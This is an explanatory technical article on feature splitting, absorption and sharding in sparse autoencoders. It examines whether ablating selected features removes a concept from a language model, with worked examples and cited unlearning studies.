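# Feature splitting in sparse autoencoders and whether concepts survive targeted feature ablation

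## Sparse autoencoders, features and what it means to ablate one

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that represents the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a short list of active features. Many of these features match something a person can name. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet and found one feature that fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and another that fires on discussions of neuroscience. Ablating a feature means switching it off while the model runs, with the aim of removing the concept it represents. But one concept often occupies several features, and usually more of them as the SAE grows. This is called feature splitting. Ablating only the most prominent feature may therefore leave the concept able to affect the model's output through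 the others, or through activity that no feature describes.

### Activation vectors and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers for each token, typically hundreds or thousands long, called the activation vector, $h$. Most of the SAEs discussed here work on the residual stream, a running sum that each layer takes its input from and adds its output to.

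One can picture $h$ as an arrow in a space with one axis for each of its numbers. Work on SAEs generally starts from the linear representation hypothesis, according to which a concept corresponds to a direction in that space, and $h$ extends further along that direction when the concept is more strongly present.

A single neuron in a large language model (one coordinate of its activation vector) rarely stands for a single concept. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied this in small networks with synthetic data, for instance by training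 a network to embed five inputs of varying importance in two dimensions.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of the problem overlap can cause. Three directions of length 1 lie in a plane at 120° to one another, so the inner product of any two is −1/2. If only the first concept is present, with strength $t$, then measuring $h$ along the three directions gives $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$, and setting the negative numbers to zero recovers the correct strengths exactly. If all three concepts are present with equal strength, however, the vectors cancel and $h$ is zero, just as it is when none of them is present. Sharing dimensions therefore works as long as few concepts occur together on the same token. Concepts with this property are called sparse, and most of what people talk about is sparse. For example, the great majority of tokens have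 nothing to do with bridges.

A neuron can respond to several concepts without superposition, as the same survey points out. If two concepts have perpendicular directions at 45° to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both concepts even though the directions don't overlap. With or without superposition, zeroing a neuron would disturb several concepts and probably remove none of them completely, so removing a concept requires finding its direction.

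### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE estimates those directions from a large sample of activations, without labels. It has two parts. The encoder turns $h$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$, one for each feature, most of them zero. The decoder adds up the features' directions, each weighted by its number in $z$, to give an approximation $\hat h$ of the original vector. In the baseline version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe, the two steps are

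$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(h - b) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat h = b + \sum_j z_j d_j .$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and $b$ and $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ are learned offsets. Row $j$ of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is the encoder direction of feature $j$ and determines when the feature fires. The vector $d_j$ is its decoder direction, which the autoencoder scales by the feature's activation and adds to the reconstruction. The dictionary is the set of all decoder directions.

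Training adjusts the encoder and decoder separately, even when they start as copies of each other. Two features can therefore have nearly the same decoder direction but fire on quite different tokens. Features with nearly the same decoder direction are near-duplicates, and they matter a good deal for ablation.

The training loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j| .$$

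The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, increases with each feature's activation and so pushes most of $z$ to zero. A higher coefficient $\lambda$ makes $z$ sparser but the reconstruction worse. Templeton and colleagues multiply each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking $z_j$ and lengthening $d_j$ to match.

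The L1 penalty has a side effect, since it pulls down the activations that ought to be large along with those that ought to be zero. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced it with a rule called TopK:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(h - b)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 .$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses the number of active features directly and needs no penalty. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a typical current setup, with a dictionary four times as wide as the activation vector, $k = 64$, and decoder directions of length 1. JumpReLU instead learns a separate firing threshold for each feature. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) fixes the average number of active features over a batch, so some tokens can use more than others.

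Neither loss has a term for concepts. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction from few active features, and if three features achieve the same loss as one, training does not favor the one. Researchers also choose the size of the dictionary, so it is not a count of anything in the model. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on the same layer. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

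### The part that the dictionary misses

The reconstruction is never exact. Write $e = h - \hat h$ for the reconstruction error. Then, by definition,

$$h = b + \sum_j z_j d_j + e .$$

Every activation is thus a constant, plus the contributions of the active features, plus a remainder that the SAE failed to reproduce.

The remainder is not negligible. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, which leaves as much as 35% in $e$. Variance is only a rough guide to importance, and a better test is to run the model without $e$ and measure how well it predicts text. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's true activation with the reconstruction from a 16-million-feature SAE, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. This result seems a better indication that $e$ contains things the model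 uses than the 98.2% that the same SAE scores on an older measure. The older measure's zero point is a model whose activations are all set to zero, which performs so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison.

### Ablation and clamping

To ablate a set $S$ of features, one runs the model up to the layer in question, passes $h$ through the encoder to obtain the activations $z$, and subtracts the contributions of the features in $S$. The remaining layers then continue from the edited vector:

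$$h' = h - \sum_{j \in S} z_j d_j = b + \sum_{j \notin S} z_j d_j + e .$$

On the right-hand side, every feature outside $S$ still makes its full contribution, including any that write nearly the same direction as a feature in $S$, and the error $e$ is unchanged. On a token where no feature in $S$ fires, the sum is zero, so $h'$ equals $h$.

Passing the edited reconstruction to the later layers, instead of the edited activation, would remove $e$ as well. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026) tried this in *Neuralyzing the Trace* and found that it harmed performance on material they wanted to keep, even before they removed any features, which is consistent with the GPT-4 result. They instead subtract the sum, scaled by an adjustable strength, from the original activation and accept that the error remains.

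Ablation is a special case of clamping, which sets a feature to a fixed value $c$ wherever the feature fires. Clamping adds $(c - z_j)d_j$ to the activation, and ablation uses $c = 0$. The choice of $c$ can make a large difference in practice. In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tested a feature that fires on text about evolution and selective pressure, using a multiple-choice question on antibiotic resistance in bats that gemma-2b-it answered correctly. With the feature at zero, the model still gave the right answer with a probability above 0.99. The probability began to fall when they clamped the feature somewhere between −10 and −15, and by about −20 the model gave a wrong answer with equally high probability. They conclude that zero ablation is ineffective and that negative values are necessary.

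This detailed result comes from one feature and one question. A negative clamp removes the feature's contribution and also pushes the activation in the direction opposite to $d_j$. That push can offset whatever other features or the error contribute along that line, and it can also disrupt the model. To check for disruption, Farrell and colleagues clamped a randomly chosen feature whenever a selected feature fired. In gemma-2-2b-it this made the unlearning much worse, so the direction mattered, but in gemma-2b-it the random directions worked as well as the real ones. A changed answer under clamping is therefore weak evidence that the concept has left the activation. Clamping also does nothing on tokens where the feature is inactive, however strong the clamp.

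### Forget sets, retain sets and the aim of unlearning

Much of the interest in removing concepts comes from machine unlearning, which means removing particular data or knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. One reason to do this is that Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Publishers also object to models trained on their articles, and developers may want models that contain less information about biological weapons.

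An unlearning problem has a forget set, which represents what the model should lose, and a retain set, which represents what it should keep. *Erase at the Core* (2026) uses a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone as its gold standard. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) describes such retraining as exact unlearning, but usually far too expensive to repeat for every request, so nearly all methods are approximations. For language models, *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) states the goal as finding an output distribution as close as possible to that of the retrained model. This means the model should reveal as little as possible about the forget set and answer everything else as before.

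The standard is harder to apply to a concept than to a list of documents, because nobody can identify every training text that taught a model what a virus is, so the forget and retain sets are only samples. Farrell and colleagues used a corpus related to bioweapons as their forget set and Wikipedia text as their retain set, and selected features that fire often on the first and rarely on the second. They tested the result on questions about hazardous biology and, to check for side effects, on unrelated subjects such as US history. They kept only the 172 of 1,273 biology questions that gemma-2b-it answered correctly under all 24 orderings of the four options, to filter out questions where the model might have guessed and had no knowledge to lose.

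Even a clean result on both sets does not show what happened inside the model. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) argues that output tests cannot distinguish deletion, which removes the internal representation, from suppression, which leaves the concept encoded but stops it from affecting the answer. Ren and colleagues place SAE editing among the methods that aim at suppression. This is right about the weights, since ablation changes only activations and the original model returns as soon as the intervention stops. It is still worth testing whether the edited activation $h'$ no longer contains the concept while the ablation is running, either with a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect the concept from activations, or by observing what the later layers do.

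### A running example

Suppose a concept occurs on 1,000 tokens of a forget set. The SAE has three near-duplicate features for it, A, B and C, which fire on separate groups of those tokens. A fourth feature, G, is unrelated to the concept but fires on some of the same tokens.

| Feature | Relation to the concept | Concept tokens on which it fires | Activation when it fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Near-duplicate of B and C | 600 | 10 |
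| B | Near-duplicate of A and C | 300 | 10 |
| C | Near-duplicate of A and B | 100 | 10 |
| G | Unrelated | 200, shared with A, B or C | 10 |

If we ignore all other features, the activation on a token where G is inactive is $b + 10d_A + e$ in the first group, $b + 10d_B + e$ in the second and $b + 10d_C + e$ in the third. Because $d_A$, $d_B$ and $d_C$ are almost the same vector, the later layers receive almost the same contribution from A, B or C on all 1,000 tokens. G is active on 200 of the concept's tokens, twice as many as C, and adds $10d_G$ on each.

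A researcher with a dictionary of thousands or millions of features does not have this table. She scores every feature by some measure of its activity on the forget set, perhaps relative to the retain set, and ablates the highest-scoring ones. Whether this removes the concept depends on whether A, B and C all rank above the cut-off and, if they do, on how much of the concept was in $e$ to begin with.

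## How one concept comes to occupy several features

In the running example, features A, B and C write almost the same direction on separate groups of tokens. SAEs trained on real language models contain such groups and also spread concepts over several features in two other ways. The three patterns differ in when the features fire and what they write into the activation.

| Pattern | When the features fire | What they write | Example |
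|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting into sub-concepts | Each fires on its own part of the concept | A direction they share, plus something specific to the part | One feature for words that start with a capital L, another for a lowercase l |
| Absorption | A general feature fires on most of the concept, and more specific features fire on the exceptions | The general feature writes the concept's direction; a specific one writes a mixture of that direction and its own | A "starts with S" feature does not fire on "short", where a feature for the word "short" fires |
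| Sharding | Each fires in separate contexts | Nearly the same direction | One feature for "the", another for "whose" and the possessive *'s* |

The term feature splitting covers all three, though some papers reserve it for sub-concepts.

### Splitting into sub-concepts

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic first described feature splitting in 2023, in *Towards Monosemanticity*. One of their dictionaries, with 512 features, had a feature for the word "the" in mathematical prose. A larger dictionary, with 16,384 features, had one for "the" in writing about complex analysis and another for "the" in topology and abstract algebra.

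The training loss alone can produce this. Suppose mathematics has two equally common sub-concepts, algebra and geometry. Let $m$ be a vector of length 1 that stands for what they share, and let $s$ be a perpendicular vector of length $\sigma$ that stands for the difference between them. The activation is $m + s$ on algebra tokens and $m - s$ on geometry tokens. A single mathematics feature with decoder direction $m$ and activation 1 leaves a squared error of $\sigma^2$ on every token. Two features that write $m + s$ and $m - s$, each scaled to length 1, leave no error, and whichever one fires needs an activation of $\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$. The losses per token are

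$$\text{one feature: } \sigma^2 + \lambda, \qquad \text{two features: } \lambda\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is 0.35 for one feature and 0.11 for two. Because $\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$ is less than $1 + \sigma^2/2$, two features give the lower loss for every $\sigma$ above zero as long as $\lambda$ is below 2. A penalty of 2 would be strong enough to switch the mathematics feature off. Under TopK, one feature is active in either case, and going from one feature to two reduces the error from $\sigma^2$ to zero.

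The SAE could instead keep the mathematics feature and add separate features for $s$ and $-s$. Two features would then fire on each token with a total activation of $1 + \sigma$, which is always more than $\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$. So the loss is lowest when the algebra and geometry features each write $m$. Ablating the algebra feature then leaves $m$ on every geometry token.

Dictionary size limits this kind of splitting. Each split uses one more feature and reduces the error by about $\sigma^2$ on the tokens concerned, so a small dictionary has room only for large and common differences, while a larger one can also represent small and rare ones. Bussmann and Leask's *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* sorts the features of a larger SAE into novel features, which carry information that the smaller SAE lacks, and reconstruction features, which represent more sparsely what the smaller SAE already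 had.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, also report that sparse autoencoders tend to "over-split" what is intuitively one concept into many features. They observed this in GPT-2 Small, on a task where the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with the name that occurs only once, and reproduced it in toy models.

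### A concept whose instances are known

Counting the features that a concept occupies requires knowing which tokens have the concept, and for most concepts no list of those tokens exists. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) therefore studied the first letter of a word, which is known from the spelling. They gave Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, prompts with examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. They then trained probes on 80% of the words to predict the letter from the residual-stream activation at the new word, and tested the probes on the rest.

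They then looked for the same information in Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on this model, with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features. For each letter, they took the feature whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. They measured its precision, the share of its firings that fall on words with that letter, and its recall, the share of the letter's words on which it fires. No SAE matched the probes on F1, which combines precision and recall into a single score. SAEs with few active features per token tended to have letter features with high precision and low recall, while SAEs with many active features tended to have the reverse. Low recall is the greater problem for ablation, because zeroing a feature changes nothing on words where it doesn't fire.

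Some of the missing recall came from ordinary splitting. In one SAE, two features matched the probe for L, one firing on lowercase and the other on uppercase. Chanin and colleagues detect such cases by training a probe on the best $k$ features and then adding one more. If the extra feature raises F1 by more than 0.03, they count it as part of a split. For L, the second feature raised F1 by about 0.08 and each later one by less than 0.01, while there was no jump for N. Splits were more common in SAEs with fewer active features.

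The uppercase and lowercase features are easy to recognise and together cover the letter, but the other losses of recall were harder to see. In an SAE at layer 3, a feature for "starts with S" with an F1 of 0.81 fired on most S words in the sample prompts but not on "short", although the probe detected the S correctly and the model could spell the word. A feature for variants of that word, such as "SHORT", fired instead.

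This "short" feature turned out to encode the letter S. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main feature's value. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. But the "short" feature fires about five times as strongly as the main feature, so it adds a similar amount along the probe's direction. Ablating it lowered the model's preference for S far more than ablating any other feature on that token. To rule out an effect from something else in the feature, Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from it and repeated the ablation, and the large effect disappeared.

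### Why absorption lowers the loss

Here "starts with S" is the parent concept and "short" is the child, so every token with the child also has the parent. Suppose their directions $p$ and $c$ are perpendicular unit vectors, and the activation is $p + c$ on tokens with the child and $p$ on tokens with only the parent.

If each concept has its own feature, both fire on a child token with activation 1, for a total activation of 2. The child's feature can instead write the merged direction $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$, which also has length 1. It then reproduces $p + c$ by firing alone with activation $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Both reconstructions are exact, but merging lowers the L1 penalty by about $0.59\lambda$ and leaves one feature active instead of two. A TopK SAE can use the freed slot to reduce some other error.

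For this to work, the parent's feature has to stay off on the child's tokens. An encoder direction of $p - c$ achieves this, because its inner product is 1 with $p$ and 0 with $p + c$. The decoder direction remains $p$, so anyone who inspects only the decoder sees a perfect "starts with S" direction and misses the exceptions, which are in the encoder.

Chanin and colleagues prove a more general version with a parameter $\delta$ that runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). In their proof the child's feature writes $c + \delta p$ without a limit on its length, so the total activation on a child token is $2 - \delta$ and falls from 2 to 1. When decoder directions must have length 1, the total becomes

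$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2},$$

which falls from 2 to 1.41. It decreases all the way as $\delta$ rises, so the length constraint reduces the saving but doesn't stop absorption part of the way.

They also trained small SAEs on synthetic data where they controlled which concepts occurred together. Four perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space stood for four concepts, and the SAE had four features. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one concept (the child) occurred only alongside another (the parent), the SAE learned the arrangement derived above and still represented the two unrelated concepts correctly. The parent was present on 25% of the inputs and the child on 5%, so the parent's feature failed to fire on the fifth of the parent's inputs that also contained the child.

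A weaker form of the effect occurs even when the child sometimes appears without its parent. When this happened 5% of the time, the parent's feature still fired on inputs with both, but at 0.67 instead of 1.00. When the parent's strength varied a little, its feature fired at only 0.22 on an input where both were at full strength, and not at all when the parent's strength fell to 0.75. A BatchTopK SAE trained on a somewhat larger synthetic set also showed absorption, even though its loss has no L1 penalty.

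### How common absorption is

To measure absorption in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues identify a letter's main features, including any that result from an ordinary split. They then collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of those features fires. For each word, they estimate how much ablating each active feature would reduce the model's score for the right letter relative to the average of the other letters. They count the word as absorbed if the feature with the largest effect has a cosine similarity of more than 0.025 with the probe and its effect is at least 1.0 greater than the next largest. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

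"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds of Gemma Scope SAEs and a smaller number trained for the study on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active features. Training a larger SAE therefore doesn't fix the problem, because a bigger dictionary has more room for features for specific words, such as "short", and each of these can absorb part of a general feature, such as "starts with S".

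The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it leaves out words on which the main feature fires weakly and words where several features absorb the letter together. It also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. At around layer 18, the model moves the information about the letter to the end of the prompt, and ablations at the original word stop having an effect. But first letters are an unusually favourable case for absorption, since any feature for a particular word fires only where the feature for its first letter should also fire. It is less clear how often absorption affects a topic such as virology, though "smallpox" is related to viruses much as "short" is related to S.

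In an editing experiment in the same paper, Chanin and colleagues zeroed the feature for a word's true first letter and set the feature for a randomly chosen letter to its usual activation. With the best SAEs, in layers 7 to 9, this substantially shifted the model's answers towards the new letter on average, but it worked completely on some words and had no effect on others. It also worked better with the 16,000-feature dictionaries than with the 65,000-feature ones. Absorption would produce both the variation between words and the difference between dictionary sizes, although other faults in the features could contribute.

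If features merge concepts that occur together, it should be possible to separate those concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) did this by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It decomposed a feature for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". An earlier account of the same method, which Chanin and colleagues cite, lists "starts with E" among the components of an Einstein feature, as expected from absorption. The meta-SAE is also trained with a sparsity objective, so its components may not be basic either. But the result is evidence against assuming that a feature is indivisible because it has a clear label.

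### Sharding into near-duplicates

Splitting and absorption both lower the loss. Sharding can leave it exactly where it was. Take a feature with decoder direction $d$ and replace it with $n$ features that all write $d$, arranged so that exactly one of them fires on each token where the original fired, with the original activation $z$. On every such token,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} z_j d = z d, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{n} |z_j| = |z|,$$

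and the number of active features is still one. The reconstruction, the L1 penalty and the TopK count are all unchanged. Nothing in either loss compares one decoder direction with another.

The argument depends on the features firing separately. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, point out that two features with the same encoder direction fire together with the same strength, so the SAE could merge them into one that writes the sum of their decoder directions, with the same reconstruction and a lower sparsity penalty. Sparsity thus discourages duplicate encoders but not duplicate decoders. Even for encoders, the pressure can be weak. Under an L1 penalty with decoder directions of length 1, merging two features whose decoder directions have a cosine of 0.74 reduces their combined activation by only about 7%, and merging exact duplicates doesn't reduce it at all. TopK does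 count the second feature toward its limit on active features.

The loss permits sharding but doesn't explain why it happens. One possible reason is that some training methods penalise dead features, which never fire. Zhang and Wang note that sharding puts these features to use without worsening reconstruction or sparsity. The form of the encoder may also contribute. An encoder direction and its threshold select the activations on one side of a flat boundary. If a concept occurs in several quite different contexts, two such boundaries may capture it with fewer false firings than one.

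Zhang and Wang also trained SAEs on synthetic data and found almost no near-duplicates. Across 105 SAEs, only 81 of about 18.6 million feature pairs had a decoder cosine of 0.7 or more. Ordinary training alone therefore does not shard features. Something about the activations of real models, or about the size and training of the SAEs used on them, must contribute.

For real models, they evaluated more than 600 SAEs, mostly on models with between 70 million and 2.7 billion parameters. They ranked the features in each SAE by dominance (a feature's share of the total activation on a token, averaged over tokens) and linked every pair of features with a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, features in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many links as the average active feature (95% confidence interval 1.51 to 1.74). The ratio was above 1 in 71.5% of the SAEs. Near-duplicates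 are therefore most common among the features that contribute most to the reconstruction, which are also obvious candidates for ablation.

Two features with nearly the same decoder direction can fire at the same positions. Zhang and Wang checked a sample of linked pairs from five SAE families and sorted the pairs by how much their firing positions overlapped.

| Firing positions | Decoder cosine at least 0.7 | Matched pairs with decoder cosine below 0.3 |
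|---|---|---|
| Largely separate | 21.5% | 80.0% |
| One feature's largely contained in the other's | 15.3% | 1.2% |
| Nearly the same | 29.9% | 2.1% |
| Partly overlapping | 33.3% | 16.7% |

The column for dissimilar pairs shows that unrelated features also usually fire separately, because each fires rarely. Separate firing is therefore evidence of sharding only when the decoder directions agree. The 21.5% is also an upper estimate for sharding in the full sense, because it doesn't account for encoder directions. In a different set of SAEs, Zhang and Wang also required the encoder directions to differ clearly, and only 2.6% to 3.8% of the near-duplicate pairs qualified, depending on how sparse the SAE was. Even so, 56.3% of SAEs with fewer than 50 active features per token had at least one such pair.

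Pairs that fire in nearly the same places make up 29.9% of the total, which is more than one would expect from the argument from sparsity. They cause fewer problems for ablation than shards do, because a search that finds one on a set of tokens has a good chance of finding the other there too.

### A pair of determiner features

Zhang and Wang closely examined one sharded pair from a TopK SAE with 65,536 features, trained on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a small open model. One feature fires on "the", and the other on possessive determiners such as "whose" and on the possessive *'s*. The cosine similarity is 0.74 between their decoder directions and 0.21 between their encoder directions.

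Across 192 Wikipedia passages, the article feature fired on 316 tokens and the possessive feature on 57, with both firing on 7. At least one of them fired on $316 + 57 - 7 = 366$ tokens, so the overlap was 7/366, or 1.9%. Ablating the article feature would leave the activation unchanged on the 50 tokens where the possessive feature fired without it.

The possessive feature writes mostly the same thing on those 50 tokens. Each decoder direction can be split into a part along the average of the two and a part perpendicular to it, and the part along the average accounts for $(1 + 0.74)/2 = 87\%$ of the squared length. Zhang and Wang tested by intervention whether the model also treats the two directions alike. They wrote 20 short prompts, such as "The committee's primary", and kept the 18 on which neither feature was active at the last word. They then added one direction or the other, at equal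 length, to the activation at that word and measured the change in the model's score for "aim" as the next word.

The article direction raised the score by 0.556 on average and the possessive direction by 0.611, with increases on 15 and 16 of the 18 prompts respectively. The two sets of changes had a cosine of 0.943 across the prompts. To check whether any sufficiently large push would have this effect, Zhang and Wang repeated the test with two unrelated features that fire about as often. The determiner directions raised the score by 0.472 more on average than the unrelated ones did. The test shows that the two directions can have similar effects, but it covers only one pair and one output word, which the researchers chose after exploratory work, so it is weak evidence of how similar the effects of a typical near-duplicate pair would be.

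Even here, sharding is hard to separate from splitting into sub-concepts, since articles and possessives are real grammatical classes. Zhang and Wang had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judge other pairs from the contexts in which each feature fired, without telling it which pairs had similar decoder directions. It consistently identified two sub-classes of the same category for 15.8% of the aligned pairs that fire separately, compared with 3.3% of unrelated pairs. In one case, one feature fired on "they" and the other on "he" and "she". For about half of the aligned pairs, the contexts were insufficient for a judgment, so it remains unclear what proportion divides a concept in a way a person would recognise.

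### Finding the features that share a concept

The simplest way to find near-duplicate features is to compare their decoder directions, which requires no labels. Comparing every pair in a dictionary of 65,536 features takes about two billion comparisons, but checking one feature before ablating it takes only 65,535. Decoder similarity also has some connection with meaning. Zhang and Wang found that pairs with higher decoder cosines tended to have more similar written explanations, with a rank correlation of 0.42.

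The algebra and geometry example shows where the method stops working. The cosine between the two features' decoder directions is

$$\frac{(m+s)\cdot(m-s)}{1+\sigma^2} = \frac{1-\sigma^2}{1+\sigma^2}.$$

The cosine between the two features is close to 1 when $\sigma$ is small and the sub-concepts barely differ. It falls to 0.7 at $\sigma = 0.42$ and to zero at $\sigma = 1$, where each feature still has a cosine of 0.71 with $m$. A search for features similar to the algebra feature would then miss the geometry feature, although both have a component along the direction for mathematics. Finding both requires comparing each feature with $m$ itself, and estimating $m$ requires labelled examples of mathematics, for instance to train a probe.

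A threshold on the cosine with a probe can fail too, since the "short" feature had a cosine of only 0.12 and made up the difference by firing strongly. What matters is the amount a feature adds along the concept's direction on a given token. Chanin and colleagues suggest a measure of this kind as an alternative way to detect absorption. With $q$ for the probe's direction, feature $j$'s share is

$$\frac{z_j\,(d_j \cdot q)}{h \cdot q}.$$

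It can be computed at every layer and can detect several absorbing features at once. Unlike an ablation, it does not show whether the model uses the feature's output. Adding features one at a time to a probe, as in the test for L, finds large sub-concepts but is poorly suited to detecting absorption, because a feature that covers a single word hardly changes F1.

If a decoder comparison does find a pair of features, firing data show whether the two are shards or duplicates that fire together. An intervention like the one on the determiner pair can then test whether the model responds to both the same way.

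### Splitting as a choice of granularity

Many researchers don't regard splitting as a defect. Chanin and colleagues consider the division of L into uppercase and lowercase harmless, and sometimes more useful than a single feature. Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find a canonical set of units, one that is unique, complete and indivisible. Larger dictionaries contained features that smaller ones lacked, and meta-SAEs could break features down further, so no size seemed to provide such a set. They argue that the choice of dictionary size is subjective, and recommend either looking for other methods or choosing the size that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose (2025), cited by Zhang and Wang, give another reason to doubt uniqueness. They found that SAEs which differed only in their random starting point shared about 30% of their features.

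On this view, algebra and geometry are just as legitimate as units as mathematics is, and the finer division helps with some removals. A developer who wants to remove a model's knowledge of how to make viruses more dangerous, but keep its knowledge of vaccines, needs separate features for the two.

The view works for removing a concept as long as the features divide it into recognisable parts and the researcher ablates every part she wants gone. Describing a concept is easier, since a few prominent features may describe mathematics well enough. If the researcher misses one sub-concept during removal, $m$ remains in the activation wherever that sub-concept occurs, and a larger dictionary usually means more parts to find.

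Under absorption, even a complete list of the features that appear to represent the concept is not enough to remove the concept alone. Ablating the parent's feature leaves the activation on the child's tokens at $p + c$, because that feature wasn't firing there. Ablating the child's feature as well removes $p$ but also $c$, so no selection of features removes only $p$. With this dictionary, ablation can't remove "starts with S" from "short" without also removing what the child's feature represents about the word. A different dictionary might represent the two separately, but finer dictionaries tend to have more absorption.

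Sharding fits the view least well, because its divisions needn't correspond to parts of the concept. Zhang and Wang give a hypothetical example in which an SAE divides a direction for colour among several features, each of which also depends on something unrelated, such as the word's grammatical role or the presence of gendered language. A researcher would have no reason to remove colour from the subjects of sentences but keep it in the objects. In the running example, ablating A leaves the concept on 400 of its 1,000 tokens, whether B and C are shards or sub-concepts that a researcher might have reason to keep.

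## How the features to remove are chosen, and what the ranking misses

Most published methods for choosing which features to remove follow roughly the same procedure:

1. Run the model on the forget and retain data and record every feature's activation on every token.
2. Score each feature by how active it is on the forget data.
3. Discard features that are too active on the retain data, or subtract that activity from the score.
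4. Keep the $k$ features with the highest scores. (This $k$ has nothing to do with the one in TopK.)
5. Choose a clamp strength, usually by trying several and testing the model's answers.

The first four steps treat each feature separately and don't check whether two features write the same direction, so a near-duplicate of a selected feature is removed only if its own score is high enough.

### Two scoring rules

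Farrell and colleagues score features by how often they fire. Let $p_F(j)$ be the fraction of forget tokens on which feature $j$ has a non-zero activation, and $p_R(j)$ the same fraction for retain tokens. They discard every feature with $p_R(j)$ above a threshold such as 0.01, sort the rest by $p_F(j)$ and take the top $k$. They call these fractions "sparsities", although a higher value means the feature fires more often. Activation strength does not affect the score, so an activation of 0.1 counts as much as one of 10. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, adopted this rule for its unlearning test, with the retain threshold, number of features and clamp strength adjustable.

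Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, work with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates an image by removing noise over many steps. Their rule uses the strength of each activation. Let $\mu_t(j, D)$ be feature $j$'s mean activation at step $t$ on dataset $D$, where $D_c$ contains the concept and $D_{\neg c}$ does not. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, the score is

$$\mathrm{score}_t(j) = \frac{\mu_t(j, D_c)}{\sum_i \mu_t(i, D_c)} - \frac{\mu_t(j, D_{\neg c})}{\sum_i \mu_t(i, D_{\neg c})}.$$

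Each fraction is the feature's share of all the activation in the dictionary. A feature that supplies 3% of the total on images of cats and 0.5% on other images scores 0.025. Cywiński and Deja select the features that score above a chosen percentile. They then multiply each selected feature's activation by a negative number, but only where the activation exceeds the feature's average over the whole dataset. *SAUCE* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same score for models that describe images, but selects a fixed number of features and multiplies their activations by −0.5.

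The two rules can disagree about a feature that is common everywhere but much more common with the concept. Farrell and colleagues' filter excludes a feature as a candidate for removal if it fires on 2% of retain tokens, even if it also fires on 60% of forget tokens. Firing on those retain tokens would probably lower the feature's SAeUron score only a little.

### The ranking on the running example

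A third score is the mean squared activation on the forget set. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, divide it by the same quantity on the retain set, keep the features with the highest ratios (the top 5% in their biology experiment), and rank those by the forget score alone. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) follows the same procedure. On the 1,000 concept tokens of the running example, the forget scores are:

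| Feature | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 600 × 10² / 1,000 | 60 |
| B | 300 × 10² / 1,000 | 30 |
| G | 200 × 10² / 1,000 | 20 |
| C | 100 × 10² / 1,000 | 10 |

With $k = 3$, the researcher removes A, B and the unrelated G. C still writes the concept at full strength on 100 tokens, and the model loses G's contribution on 200 tokens. Ranking by firing frequency gives the same order, because all four features fire with an activation of 10.

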